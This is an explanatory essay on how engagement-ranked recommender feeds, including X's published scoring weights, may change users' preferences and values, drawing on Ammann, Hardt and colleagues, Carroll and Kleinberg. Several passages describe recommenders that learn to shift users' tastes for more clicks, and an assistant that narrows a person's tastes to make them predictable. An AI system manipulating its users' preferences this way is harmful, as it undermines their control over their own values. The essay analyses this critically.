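# How Recommender Systems Can Exploit Malleable Human Values: Ranking, Engagement and Preference Change

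## How feeds choose content, and what it means for values to be malleable

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs or products, for each user. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) describes their use in social media, news aggregators, music and video streaming, online shopping and advertising. Unlike a search engine, a recommender usually works without a query. This helps people find news they could not search for because they had not heard of it, but it also means that the company running the system decides most of what they see.

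Most large platforms use engagement-based ranking, which puts at the top whatever a user seems most likely to engage with. Engagement means measured behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. The older alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

Critics have long complained that engagement-based feeds waste people's time. A more serious charge is that feeds change what people want, by ordering their choices and favouring whatever holds their attention. Stray and colleagues call the evidence on social media recommendation mixed for adolescent well-being, polarization and news consumption. The charge is hard to assess partly because it covers several kinds of change, which researchers have to measure in different ways.

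### From a request to a ranked list

X (formerly Twitter) is the easiest platform to follow in detail because it has published both ranking code and the numbers that code uses. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, traces what happens when a user opens the For You feed.

The system first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Its Thunder component keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. Its Phoenix component finds promising posts from other accounts by converting the user and each post into learned representations, long lists of numbers that a model has fitted to past behaviour. The user's list draws on both recent activity and a lasting record, so a change in habits shifts the candidate pool without erasing the influence of earlier behaviour.

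A ranking model then predicts how this user would respond to each candidate. In its own description of the code, X calls the model a Grok-based transformer, a relative of the network behind the chatbot Grok. It makes about sixty predictions per post. How likely is this person to like it, reply, repost it, copy the link, follow the author? How likely are they to mute, block or report? How many seconds will they spend looking? Everything on the list is something the user might do. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

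score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

The system then makes several adjustments. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75%, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. The system may move one little-seen post from a small account up to around slot 15 or 16, and it also spreads out similar posts. It then sorts the remaining posts, selects 50, drops any that fail its visibility rules and shows 35.

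### What the weights reward

Twitter first published its recommendation algorithm's weights in 2023. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply and 12.0 for a click through to a profile. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an explanatory web page, gives the same figures for likes and replies. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, gives a reply 27 times the weight of a repost, apparently from a version of the file that Twitter soon replaced.

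Suppose the model predicts that a user has a 10% chance of liking Post A and a 1% chance of replying to it. With the 2023 weights, Post A scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185. Post B has a 2% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 13.5 = 0.685. Post B ranks higher because the user is more likely to reply to it, even though they are less likely to like it.

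A reply can be a thank-you or an insult, and this sum counts both the same way. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, acknowledged this problem in August 2026, after a study reported that X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with the values users said they held. In a post included in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait, and that X had since given it a "15x boost" on friends' posts. He claimed that ragebait had fallen a lot as a result, but Engadget's reporter did not notice a large drop.

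The August code appears to contain the same change, but on a smaller scale than Bier's wording suggests. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the ordinary reply weight is now 5, and X adds 15 for original posts by the user's mutual follows, which makes their weight 20, four times the ordinary one. The same two posts then score as follows.

| Weights | Like | Reply | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
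| 2023 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.185 | 0.685 |
| August 2026 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.100 | 0.260 |
| August 2026, mutual follow | 0.5 | 20 | 0.250 | 1.010 |

Post B ranks first every time. The boost favors friends' posts over strangers' posts, which may well reduce quarrels with strangers, but among friends' posts it widens the lead of the post that draws replies.

Negative weights can reverse the order. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* gives about −43 for "not interested", −31 for a block, −59 for a mute and −234 for a report. Under the ordinary August weights, Post B leads by 0.16. If the model predicts that the user is even 0.4 percentage points more likely to press "not interested" on Post B than on Post A, Post A ranks higher. So the formula rewards posts that provoke people without leading them to ask for fewer such posts.

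Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. Some readers divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are also far rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to have a noticeable effect on the sum. The ratio of two weights therefore doesn't measure how much the company cares about each action.

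### What X has released, and what it has not

Twitter published part of its code on March 31, 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, reviewed the release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Twitter withheld the trained models and the data behind them on privacy grounds, and also withheld most of the code for detecting posts that break its rules. It published the weights in its ranking formula separately from the code. Narayanan considered these weights the most important part of the release, and believed no major social media platform had published such a formula before.

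Musk had promised to keep the code current, but he did not do so until a new release in January 2026, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. Bessi (2026) reports in *xAI* that outsiders could read this release but not run it, and that it lacked model weights (the learned numbers inside the prediction model, not the weights in the scoring formula). A large update followed in May. In August X published the scoring weights and far more of the ranking and filtering code. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* that people outside the company could now run the ranker themselves.

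Parts of X's ranking system are still not public. *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* (Kumari, 2026) reports that X keeps private the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that publishing them would help spammers. In October Musk announced new models to predict viewing time and to find posts that people read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that X has not disclosed how much these will count relative to the older signals. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unconfirmed reading of a still later version by a user named Mick, describes labels that remove a post's reply points if it fishes for replies. The final switch for that rule is missing from the public code, so Mick could only guess that it is on. Mick also reports that the weight on "not interested" moved from −43.2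 in August to −55.72 and that the weight on a like rose to 0.708, so any worked example needs a date.

Even a complete release of the source code would not answer the main question of what the feedback loop between ranking and behaviour does to people, though experiments might. The ranking changes what users do, and their behaviour trains the next ranking. A post's score affects its reach through this loop. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four, but Narayanan warned against reading this as two to four times the audience.

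### Wants, choices and time horizons

Choice architecture is the way options are presented (their order, the defaults, the prompts), as distinct from the options themselves. Sorting a fixed list is an example, as is X's making For You the default timeline. In a feed, ranking an option low can amount to removing it. According to Social Media Today, the average X user sees only 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed, so a post ranked three-hundredth is technically available but very unlikely to be seen.

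The formula also depends on a view about what counts as evidence of what people want. Revealed preferences are inferred from people's behaviour, while stated preferences are what people say they want when asked. A woman may say in a survey that she would like fewer political arguments in her feed and then join one every evening. It isn't obvious which to believe, because people give flattering answers to surveys and also do things on impulse that they later regret. X's score relies almost entirely on behaviour, though the "not interested" button lets users object directly.

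Dwell time, the number of seconds someone spends on a post, reflects very little deliberate choice. Narayanan was pleased to find no sign of it in the 2023 formula, because ranking by such signals favours content that people can't help staring at but would never endorse. The August 2026 code gives each predicted second a weight of 0.004. If the formula uses raw seconds, thirty predicted seconds add 0.12 to a post's score, more than the 0.05 added by a 10% chance of a like. Together with the October announcement, this suggests that X has moved towards ranking by less deliberate signals.

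A myopic recommender optimises only the user's response to the next item or screen, while a long-horizon recommender optimises engagement summed over many future interactions, E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ, and so has to account for how each item changes the user's later responses. Suppose a user has a steady 10% chance of clicking on a puzzle. The chance of clicking on a political video starts at 8% but rises by one percentage point with each one shown. A myopic system always shows puzzles, because 10% is more than 8%. Over ten items, puzzles yield one expected click and political videos yield 1.25. A long-horizon system that has learned this pattern therefore shows the political videos, and the user ends up with a stronger taste for politics.

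The myopic system in this example leaves the user's taste unchanged only because of the starting numbers. If the political video had started at 11%, the system would have shown it instead and shifted the user's taste, without calculating the benefit of doing so. X's published sum is myopic in form, since it scores reactions to the current post. But people choose the weights, and if they choose ones that bring users back next month, the sum serves a long-horizon aim.

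### Five things a feed might change

Suppose a feed starts showing a man videos of arguments between drivers and cyclists, and he stops scrolling to look. Researchers can establish this change in his attention with eye-tracking, scrolling logs or dwell time. But people slow down to look at a road accident and then drive on, so the change does not mean that he will do anything else.

Next he starts replying, and watches an hour of the videos a week. The platform's logs will record this change in his behaviour, but not the reason for it. If the feed offers more of these videos, he will watch more of them even if his tastes stay the same, and he may be replying because he thinks the drivers are wrong. His clicks are therefore weak evidence of his opinions on current issues. Researchers measure those by asking him directly, for example whether he supports the city's plan for cycle lanes. In stronger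 studies, they randomly assign people to different feeds and ask each group the same question.

A user who turns against a plan may only have learned what it costs. His preferences, meaning what he would pick from a given set of options, could be unchanged. To detect a change in preferences, a researcher needs his ratings or choices from before and after exposure to the feed, made from a menu that the feed has not arranged. If he used to choose gardening videos from such a menu and now chooses videos of quarrels, his preferences have changed.

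Values are more basic than tastes. Stray and colleagues adopt a definition of values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Psychologists measure them with questionnaires, such as one based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, which covers 19 qualities including tolerance and dominance. The man's new taste in videos might reflect an existing concern for his own safety on the road, in which case his questionnaire answers would not change. There would be a good case that the feed had changed his values only if he came to care less about tolerance itself and this lasted after the videos stopped.

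A trial that finds no change in people's opinions after a few weeks does not rule out a slow change in their tastes, because it did not measure tastes and was too short to detect a slow change.

### The claim that values are malleable

This matters mainly if values can change. Nora Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that a person's values can change, and typically do, over the course of a life. She calls this value malleability. A person can replace, add or refine a value. Someone who gives up meat after rethinking the moral standing of animals has replaced one. Someone who values courage and comes to value compassion too has added one. Someone who took honesty to mean not telling lies, and later extends it to misleading silences, has refined one. In each case, Ammann requires that the change show in the person's reasoning and conduct and that it could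 have gone another way, so obeying a gunman does not count.

Ammann's everyday evidence that values are malleable starts with childhood. A child who wants to be a vet may grow up to care about music instead, and children have no position on many matters on which adults hold firm views, such as marriage or pacifism. Ammann uses the example of a child who hates violence to answer the objection that the adult's values were there all along, waiting to unfold. That child might become a pacifist, or might conclude that only a strong state keeps violence down. If experience determines which view the child adopts, the values were not fixed. Saying that something hidden in the child determines it adds an unobservable entity to the theory without helping anyone predict the outcome.

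Adults, too, are often unsure what they think about questions such as the moral status of animals or of people not yet born, and deciding can mean extending or revising a value. Ammann's most general argument is that human minds are limited and people keep encountering situations that no one has considered. Nobody can already hold a value about something they have no concept of, so forming one changes their values. She also draws on two accounts from philosophy. L. A. Paul describes transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which change people in ways they cannot foresee. Agnes Callard describes aspiration, in which people set out to acquire a value they only partly understand.

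The strongest objection is that all these changes are shallow and leave a person's fundamental values intact. In Ammann's example, a person who likes chocolates believes there are some in a yellow box. When they learn that the box is empty, they lose interest in it but still like chocolate. Similarly, someone who learns to love poetry may only have found a new way to get pleasure. Ammann's view is compatible with this objection if "fundamental" values are merely harder to change, but not if they never change. The claim that they never change is hard to refute, largely because almost any change can be redescribed as a new means to pleasure. Even if it is true, it offers little reassurance about feeds, because a system that changed what gives a person pleasure would still have changed that person considerably.

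Ammann's reasoning and familiar observations support the modest conclusion that experience can change people's values. Ammann doesn't estimate how quickly this happens, and growing up takes far longer than most experiments on feeds. Parents, teachers and novels also change people's values, and such change is not in itself harmful, so Ammann calls it illegitimate only when it impairs a person's ability to direct or correct it.

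The claim that recommender systems exploit malleable values depends on three further claims, all of which can be tested. First, the order of items must affect people's choices even when the items stay the same. Second, the content that gets the most engagement must differ from what people value. Third, exposure to that content must change what people want, not only what they look at and click on. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a feed might influence clicks for years without changing its users' tastes.

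## The argument that recommenders exploit malleable values

Ammann's argument against recommenders rests on four claims. The first three are the premises of *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, the series of posts that includes her essay on malleability, and the fourth applies them to recommenders.

1. Human values are malleable.
2. Some changes in values are legitimate and others are illegitimate.
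3. AI systems can affect how people's values change, and will become better able to do so.
4. Recommenders already cause illegitimate change. They do it through the order of their recommendations, and by exploiting psychological features that make some content compelling whatever the viewer values.

Ammann, who also presented the argument in the workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, concludes that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate value change. A feed that kept showing a teenager whatever she liked at thirteen might harm her by preventing legitimate change, even if it didn't change her values itself.

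She spends little time on the third premise. Values usually change when people reflect, learn something or have a new experience, and a system that selects what people read and watch can affect all three. This is hard to dispute, but it is equally true of a newspaper or a public library, and it doesn't tell us how large the effect is. The main disagreement is over what makes a change in values illegitimate, and whether recommenders cause such changes.

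### The test of legitimacy

Ammann judges a change in values by how it came about rather than by whether the result is good, because when someone's values change, so does their standard for judging the change. A new parent may be happy with a life they would have found dull five years earlier, and it isn't clear which judgment should count. She takes the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures of institutions, so a voter can think a government legitimate and still dislike everything it does.

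A change passes her test to the extent that the person directs it and can still slow, stop or redirect it. She illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz.

Daniel finds jazz boring and falls asleep at a concert a friend takes him to. But he suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, until he loves jazz as much as his friend does. He acts on what Agnes Callard calls proleptic reasons, which rest on a value the person only partly grasps so far. At first Daniel can't say what is good about jazz, but he has an inkling, and he could give up at any point.

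Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love the music. She may have freely chosen to attend the first few meetings, but after that the cult's methods leave her little say in what happens to her. Ammann therefore calls the change illegitimate, even though Elsa ends up with the same taste as Daniel.

In Ammann's example, Finley has no view about jazz until a recommender starts showing videos about its joys. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed, goes to concerts and reads books about it. Finley didn't start with an inkling that jazz was worth exploring, the company's commercial interests shaped the recommendations, and such platforms can encourage compulsive viewing. All of this weakens Finley's ability to reflect and change course, though far less than the cult weakens Elsa's. Ammann concludes that the case is neither clearly legitimate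 nor clearly illegitimate.

This is in tension with the fourth premise. In her later essay on recommenders, Ammann calls a change in people's values illegitimate when a firm's power to steer them drives it, because they took no meaningful part in the change and were less able to correct it. Finley's story seems to be such a case. Ammann allows that legitimacy may come in degrees, so the fourth premise is easier to defend as a claim that recommenders make value change less legitimate than it would otherwise be. How much less depends on details that differ between platforms, such as whether Finley would notice the drift towards jazz and whether pressing "not interested" would stop it.

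### Performative power

To show that recommenders can steer people at all, Ammann draws on work about competition between digital platforms. Regulators find it hard to say how powerful a platform is when its service is free and nobody can agree on the boundaries of its market. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure that needs neither prices nor market boundaries. Performative power is the largest average change in participants' data that a firm can cause by an action open to it. In symbols:

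P = sup over f ∈ F of (1/|U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))], with the sum running over every u ∈ U

Here U is the set of participants and |U| is their number. F is the set of actions the firm could take, such as introducing a new ranking model. z(u) is a participant's current data, and z_f(u) is what their data would be if the firm took action f. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, and E averages over chance. "Sup" is short for supremum, which here is in effect the largest average change that any available action would produce.

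Suppose three viewers watch 10, 20 and 30 minutes of some genre a day, and would watch 16, 20 and 24 minutes under a different ranking. The changes are 6, 0 and 6 minutes, so the average distance is 4 minutes. If this is the only other ranking the firm could use, P is 4. Total viewing is 60 minutes either way, so an analyst who looked only at the total would conclude that the ranking made no difference.

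Now suppose the firm has a third option, which adds 3 minutes for everyone. Total viewing rises to 69 minutes, but the average distance is only 3, so P stays at 4. Performative power therefore doesn't measure whether a firm uses its power or how much it earns by doing so.

If the firm had many more rankings to choose from, some might move viewers further. Any one action that researchers test therefore gives a lower bound on P. For example, Hardt and colleagues prove that the effect of swapping the top two items in a list can give such a bound, provided that what one viewer sees doesn't affect what another consumes.

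### Fitting people and steering them

A recommender's predictions can come true because it has learned what people are like or because it has changed what they do. Ammann describes a related choice using the old philosophical idea of direction of fit. On the usual view, beliefs should fit the world, while people try to make the world fit their values. If values are malleable, a person and a feed can come to match better because the feed has changed or because the person's values have.

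Hardt and colleagues distinguish ex-ante from ex-post optimisation. In ex-ante optimisation, a firm trains its model on data it already has and treats people's behaviour as fixed. In ex-post optimisation, it chooses the model that will do best on the data people produce after the model goes live, and so accounts for the model's effect on them.

The three viewers show the difference. Suppose the firm wants accurate predictions and has two crude models that both predict 20 minutes for everyone. The first produces the current ranking, and the second produces the ranking that leads to 16, 20 and 24 minutes. On the existing data, both models have errors of 10, 0 and 10 minutes, or 6.67 on average, so ex-ante optimisation gives the firm no reason to switch to the second. But after a switch, the errors would be 4, 0 and 4 minutes, or 2.67 on average. With the same predictions, the errors would be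 smaller only because the viewers had become more alike.

The gain from steering has a limit, which depends on performative power. Write PR(θ) for the average loss (here, the average error) that model θ incurs once it is live. If θ_SL is the ex-ante choice and θ_PO the ex-post choice, then

PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4LP

where L is the most that the loss can change when a participant's data moves by one unit. The 4 comes from counting distances. No action moves the data by more than P on average from where it is now, so the data under any two models can differ by at most 2P. The ex-ante model is the best one on some earlier set of data. Moving from that earlier data to the data the model itself produces can add at most 2LP to its loss. The ex-post model might likewise have done up to 2LP worse on the earlier data than it does on its own. Together these make 4LP.

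With the three viewers, L is 1, because an error changes by at most one minute when viewing changes by one minute. The bound is then 4 × 1 × 4 = 16 minutes, while the actual gain is 4 minutes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note in a later survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), that the bound need not be tight. It is most informative when P is zero, because a firm that can't influence anyone can only fit people as they are. They compare a firm without this power to a price taker, a seller too small to affect the market price, and a firm with positive power to a price maker.

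Hardt and colleagues count A/B testing as a form of ex-post optimisation. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to two random groups of users and compares the results. A company that keeps whichever ranking does better is choosing between the behaviours that the rankings produce, even if nobody there has thought about steering users.

### Changed data and changed values

Ammann treats performative power as a measure of a firm's ability to change people's values from outside. In a footnote, she grants that a change in the data may have other causes, but says it can, and typically will, involve a good deal of value change. It is reasonable to say that it can, but she gives no evidence that it typically will, and the research she draws on contains clear cases of performative power without value change.

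Traffic is one example. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that when a navigation service predicts a clear road, it sends drivers onto that road and may fill it up. A service with millions of users has a lot of performative power over routes, but it doesn't change where the drivers want to go.

Video makers may also alter the length, type or description of their videos to rank higher. Hardt and colleagues model this kind of adjustment by assuming that participants weigh the drawbacks of changing against the benefit of a favourable prediction. The firm's power in this model depends on how much better its service is than the alternatives. It is greatest for a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each person, and can fall to zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes. Participants change their data in response to an incentive, but their values stay the same.

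The viewing times also don't show whether the viewers' values changed. Restoring the old ranking would help to find out. If viewing went straight back to 10, 20 and 30 minutes, the new ranking had probably changed only what people did while it was in force. If viewing stayed at 16, 20 and 24 minutes, they might have acquired a habit or a taste, and it would take further questions to find out whether anything they cared about had changed.

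Researchers can choose what z stands for in the definition, so they could let it be a person's ratings of items from a neutral menu, or their answers to a values questionnaire. Performative power would then measure something much closer to what concerns Ammann. But a lower bound for one choice of z doesn't carry over to another. Proof that a firm can move clicks by 20%, for example, doesn't establish a minimum for its power to move questionnaire answers. A large figure also wouldn't show that anyone had been harmed. Hardt and colleagues say explicitly that power and harm are distinct concepts and that inferring harm from power takes additional argument. They offer the measure as a way to flag markets that deserve investigation.

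### Accidental and incentivised influence

Ammann also expects firms' steering to make people's values simpler and more alike, because firms profit from behaviour they can predict. She gives the example of an AI assistant that improves its record by narrowing someone's tastes until they always ask for burger and fries.

Micah Carroll, first author on a 2022 paper about how recommenders shift the preferences of simulated users, disagreed in a comment under her essay, pointing out that a system can sometimes do better by making people less predictable. If someone's preferences kept changing within a range where almost any recommendation would succeed, the system would score well without having to predict them. Clickbait, for example, may get a click while making the person's later preferences harder to predict.

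Carroll's main distinction is between accidental and incentivised influence. Any effect a myopic recommender has on people's tastes is accidental, a side effect that is not part of its objective. Carroll compares this to the arrival of television, which changed how people made and consumed information. He also counts as accidental the tendency of recommenders to make consumption more uniform, which Ammann had cited in support of her argument. Influence is incentivised when changing people raises the system's score and the system's training takes this into account, as with the long-horizon recommender that learned to show political videos instead of puzzles. Carroll considers this kind more worrying. He thinks most current recommenders are too myopic for it, but notes that longer-horizon methods are already being tried in many of them.

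Carroll also objects to framing the problem as a profit-seeking firm steering people on purpose, because the problem would remain even if the firm cared only about its users' interests. Suppose a public library trains a recommender to make readers as satisfied as possible with their books over the next year. The system could do this by finding them better books or by making them easier to please. To rule out the latter, the library would have to specify which changes in taste are acceptable, and nobody knows how to do that fully. Any gap in the rules would allow changes that raise the satisfaction score but that the library never wanted. Carroll therefore prefers models of decisions made over many steps to performative power, which covers effects only one step ahead. He proposes judging a system's actions by the preferences a person would have developed without it.

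In her answer, Ammann accepted much of this, agreeing that present recommenders are myopic in Carroll's sense and that the pressure towards predictability comes from prediction together with the economic setting in which firms use it. But she added that whether an effect counts as accidental depends on where one draws the boundary of the optimiser, since a myopic ranking model is run by a company that seeks revenue within a market. She took limited comfort in placing the cause in the economic setting, because it is very hard to keep AI models out of commercial use.

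Her answer is good but limited, and A/B testing shows how it could work. Suppose one ranking wins more clicks on the first day and another brings more people back after three months. A company that runs one-day tests will keep the first ranking, while a company that runs three-month tests will keep the second, along with any change in users that made them return. Both rankings may be myopic as software, because the long horizon lies in the company's choice between them. But this answer shifts the accusation from the recommender to the company and makes it depend on how companies test and select their systems.

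Carroll's distinction also weakens the fourth premise less than it may seem to, because Ammann's test of legitimacy does not depend on whether a change was planned. A change that the person could neither direct nor correct fails the test even if it was accidental. The distinction does matter for choosing a remedy. A designer may be able to remove an accidental effect with a small adjustment, but if a system gains from changing people, blocking one route leaves an incentive to find another.

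### Preferences about preferences

Ammann's test concerns the process. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that studying the process alone cannot distinguish manipulation from welcome change. Suppose the same cooking videos give two people a taste for elaborate baking. One had wanted a hobby and is delighted, while the other had been trying to eat less sugar and is dismayed. The chain of causes could be identical, so the difference has to lie in their meta-preferences, the preferences each of them wanted to have.

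Ashton and Franklin call a preference about one's own preferences a meta-preference. Someone who enjoys a film and wishes they didn't has a guilty pleasure. Someone who dislikes exercise may also dislike that about themselves. Meta-preferences can also concern the future. One of the authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender could wrong him by pushing his tastes in a direction he doesn't want, or by showing him so few mushroom recipes that he never comes to like them. A guilty pleasure is a less reliable guide to how someone wants their tastes to change, since many people have one and don't want to lose it.

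The argument adds to the doubts about ranking by behaviour. *Recommended Selves* (2026) traces these doubts to the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that finding out what people prefer takes introspection and discussion as well as observing their behaviour. The paper concludes that recommenders, by design, fail to match people's second-order desires (desires about desires).

Ashton and Franklin suggest asking users. If a system could predict how an item would affect a user, it could show them that prediction in advance and let them decide, somewhat as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. A user classified as a lover of 1970s musicals could reply that the musicals were a one-off, and the system would then treat that evening as an anomaly.

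That condition is hard to meet, because a system would have to know how each recommendation affects a person's tastes, which researchers find very hard to measure. Another difficulty is that nobody can give fully informed consent to a transformative experience, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains, it gives people knowledge they could not have had otherwise. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a recommender might influence the meta-preferences themselves and then satisfy them.

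Elsa shows why this last problem is serious. If she were asked a year after joining the cult whether she is happy to love jazz, she would presumably say yes, but her approval is part of what the cult produced. Asking beforehand would be better, but Finley would have shrugged at the same question before watching the first video. Meta-preferences therefore help most with people like the would-be mushroom eater, who already have a view about how their tastes should change. For everyone else, it seems necessary to look at the process after all, and the two approaches work better together than alone.

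### Paternalism, schools and advertisements

Whoever applies any such test may end up overruling people about their own lives. Finley loves jazz and has no complaints, so a regulator who declared the new passion illegitimate would be claiming to know better than Finley how freely it arose. Ammann's test avoids one form of paternalism because it doesn't depend on whether jazz is worth loving, but someone still has to judge how much control Finley had. *Performative Paternalism*, a preprint about scientific predictions that influence what they predict, considers four strategies for avoiding the harms of steering people through predictions. It finds that none is enough by itself to keep out illegitimate influences on values.

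In response to Ammann's essay on legitimacy, one reader observed that people absorb the values of almost any group they join, and that this is usually fine. Another suggested that someone might sensibly commit to a change they could not then interrupt, and approve of it both before and after, as when crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Ammann took the bridge example seriously and acknowledged that her test would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless everyone affected had some way to back out. She accepts this consequence because she thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse.

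Schools are also a hard case for the test. A seven-year-old doesn't choose to attend, can't leave, and comes out with values that teachers and classmates helped to form. Ammann calls her account provisional and intends to examine parenting and education in later work. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, offers some help by distinguishing aspiration, which is a person's own work, from getting better at serving the values one already has and from being changed by someone or something else. A student who struggles through a difficult novel because she senses that there is something in it resembles Daniel more than Elsa. This covers willing students better than seven-year-olds, whose schooling needs another justification, perhaps that it makes them better able to examine and revise their values when they grow up. A platform could in principle defend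 its feed in the same way, but it would have to show that users do become better at this.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes limiting the amount of influence. It treats preference change as natural, but large or rapid shifts driven by a system as a concern, especially when they leave people worse off. It would compare how someone's preferences develop under the system with how they would develop under a baseline, and cap both the total divergence and the divergence at each step. In education the baseline might be a human tutor, so a teaching program could change its pupils about as much as a good teacher would. This avoids the absurd conclusion that all teaching is wrong. But it moves most of the difficulty to the choice of baseline, and people will disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about legitimacy. A cap on size could also rule out a large change that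 someone had wanted for years while permitting a small one that they would hate.

People's intuitions are more divided about advertising than about schools. A soft-drink poster at a bus stop reaches people who never asked to see it, serves a company's commercial interests and uses colours and slogans that work on nearly everyone. Much the same features counted against Finley's recommender. The differences are of degree. A feed adapts to each user, while the poster is the same for everyone, and in Hardt and colleagues' model the ability to personalise increases a firm's power. People also spend far longer with their feeds than at bus stops. Someone who already thinks the poster illegitimate can readily accept Ammann's fourth premise, though recommenders are then only one of many illegitimate influences. If the poster seems harmless, a defender of the premise needs to say how much control a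 person must lose before an influence becomes illegitimate, and Ammann's account does not yet give a threshold.

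## Models and simulations of recommenders that change their users

A feed can leave people worse off without changing what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show this by modeling a platform whose only goal is to make its users better off. Its designers can't measure welfare directly, so they use engagement as a proxy. The paper compares them to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

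In most other models in this area, exposure changes people's tastes, and the results depend on assumptions about how that happens. It is therefore useful to know how much a model can explain without those assumptions.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, based on a realistic estimate of what the visit will be worth. Only the reflective self's benefit counts as the user's welfare.

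Four numbers describe a visit. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth v to it on average. Every item also takes time the user could have spent on something else, which would have been worth W. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. Each item hooks the impulsive self with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness.

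The reflective self's interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net benefit of v − W. After that the user would like to leave, but stays until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. So

expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If expected welfare would be negative, the user doesn't open the app, and both are zero. Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.8, and the platform makes its content steadily more moreish.

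| Moreishness (p) | Expected session (items) | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 5/7 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

The platform logs session lengths but not user welfare. Its designers would see sessions grow by half and then drop to zero as the user goes "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises session length leaves the user with zero welfare.

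Better content can produce the same logs. If the platform instead keeps p at zero and raises q from 0.8 to 5/6, sessions also grow from 5 items to 6, but welfare rises from 2.5 to 3. The designers cannot tell from session length alone which of the two changes they made. A well-meaning outsider whose browser plug-in reranked the feed using the user's past activity would have the same difficulty.

Moreishness isn't always bad either, because content that hooks people is often more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with p, as v = 1.5 + 0.8p. Welfare then peaks at 3.5 when p is 0.5 and sessions average 6 items. Up to that point, engagement is a good guide to welfare. But session length keeps growing until p is about 0.86, when sessions average nearly 11 items and welfare has fallen back to zero.

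In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, earlier items don't change how much the user values later ones, which is why they distinguish moreishness from addiction. A person who regrets their evenings on an app, or deletes it after months of heavy use, fits the model without any change in taste, so regret is weak evidence that a feed has changed anyone's preferences. The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, and someone who enjoys silly videos and feels guilty about it only when asked might reasonably disagree.

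### Why it can pay to change the user

Now suppose exposure changes tastes, as in the example of puzzles and political videos. A user clicks on A with probability 0.6 and on B with probability 0.5, but seeing B once raises the probability for B to 0.9. The recommender makes two recommendations in a row. A myopic recommender picks A both times, for 1.2 expected clicks. A long-horizon recommender picks B both times, for 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 expected clicks. It gives up 0.1 expected clicks on the first recommendation to gain 0.3 on the second.

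Over ten items, the same sacrifice would bring a net gain of 2.6 clicks. Over a longer horizon, even much smaller changes in taste can produce a net gain. If seeing B raised its click probability only to 0.61, B would get just 0.01 more expected clicks per item than A, but the accumulated gain would exceed the initial loss from the twelfth item on.

If B starts at 0.65 instead, the myopic recommender shows B both times and changes the user just as much, without planning to. Facebook researchers published a model of this kind of drift in 2021. In the model, if exposure shifts tastes mildly and nobody intervenes, even a slight preference for one category can lead the system to recommend more and more from it. They call this preference amplification.

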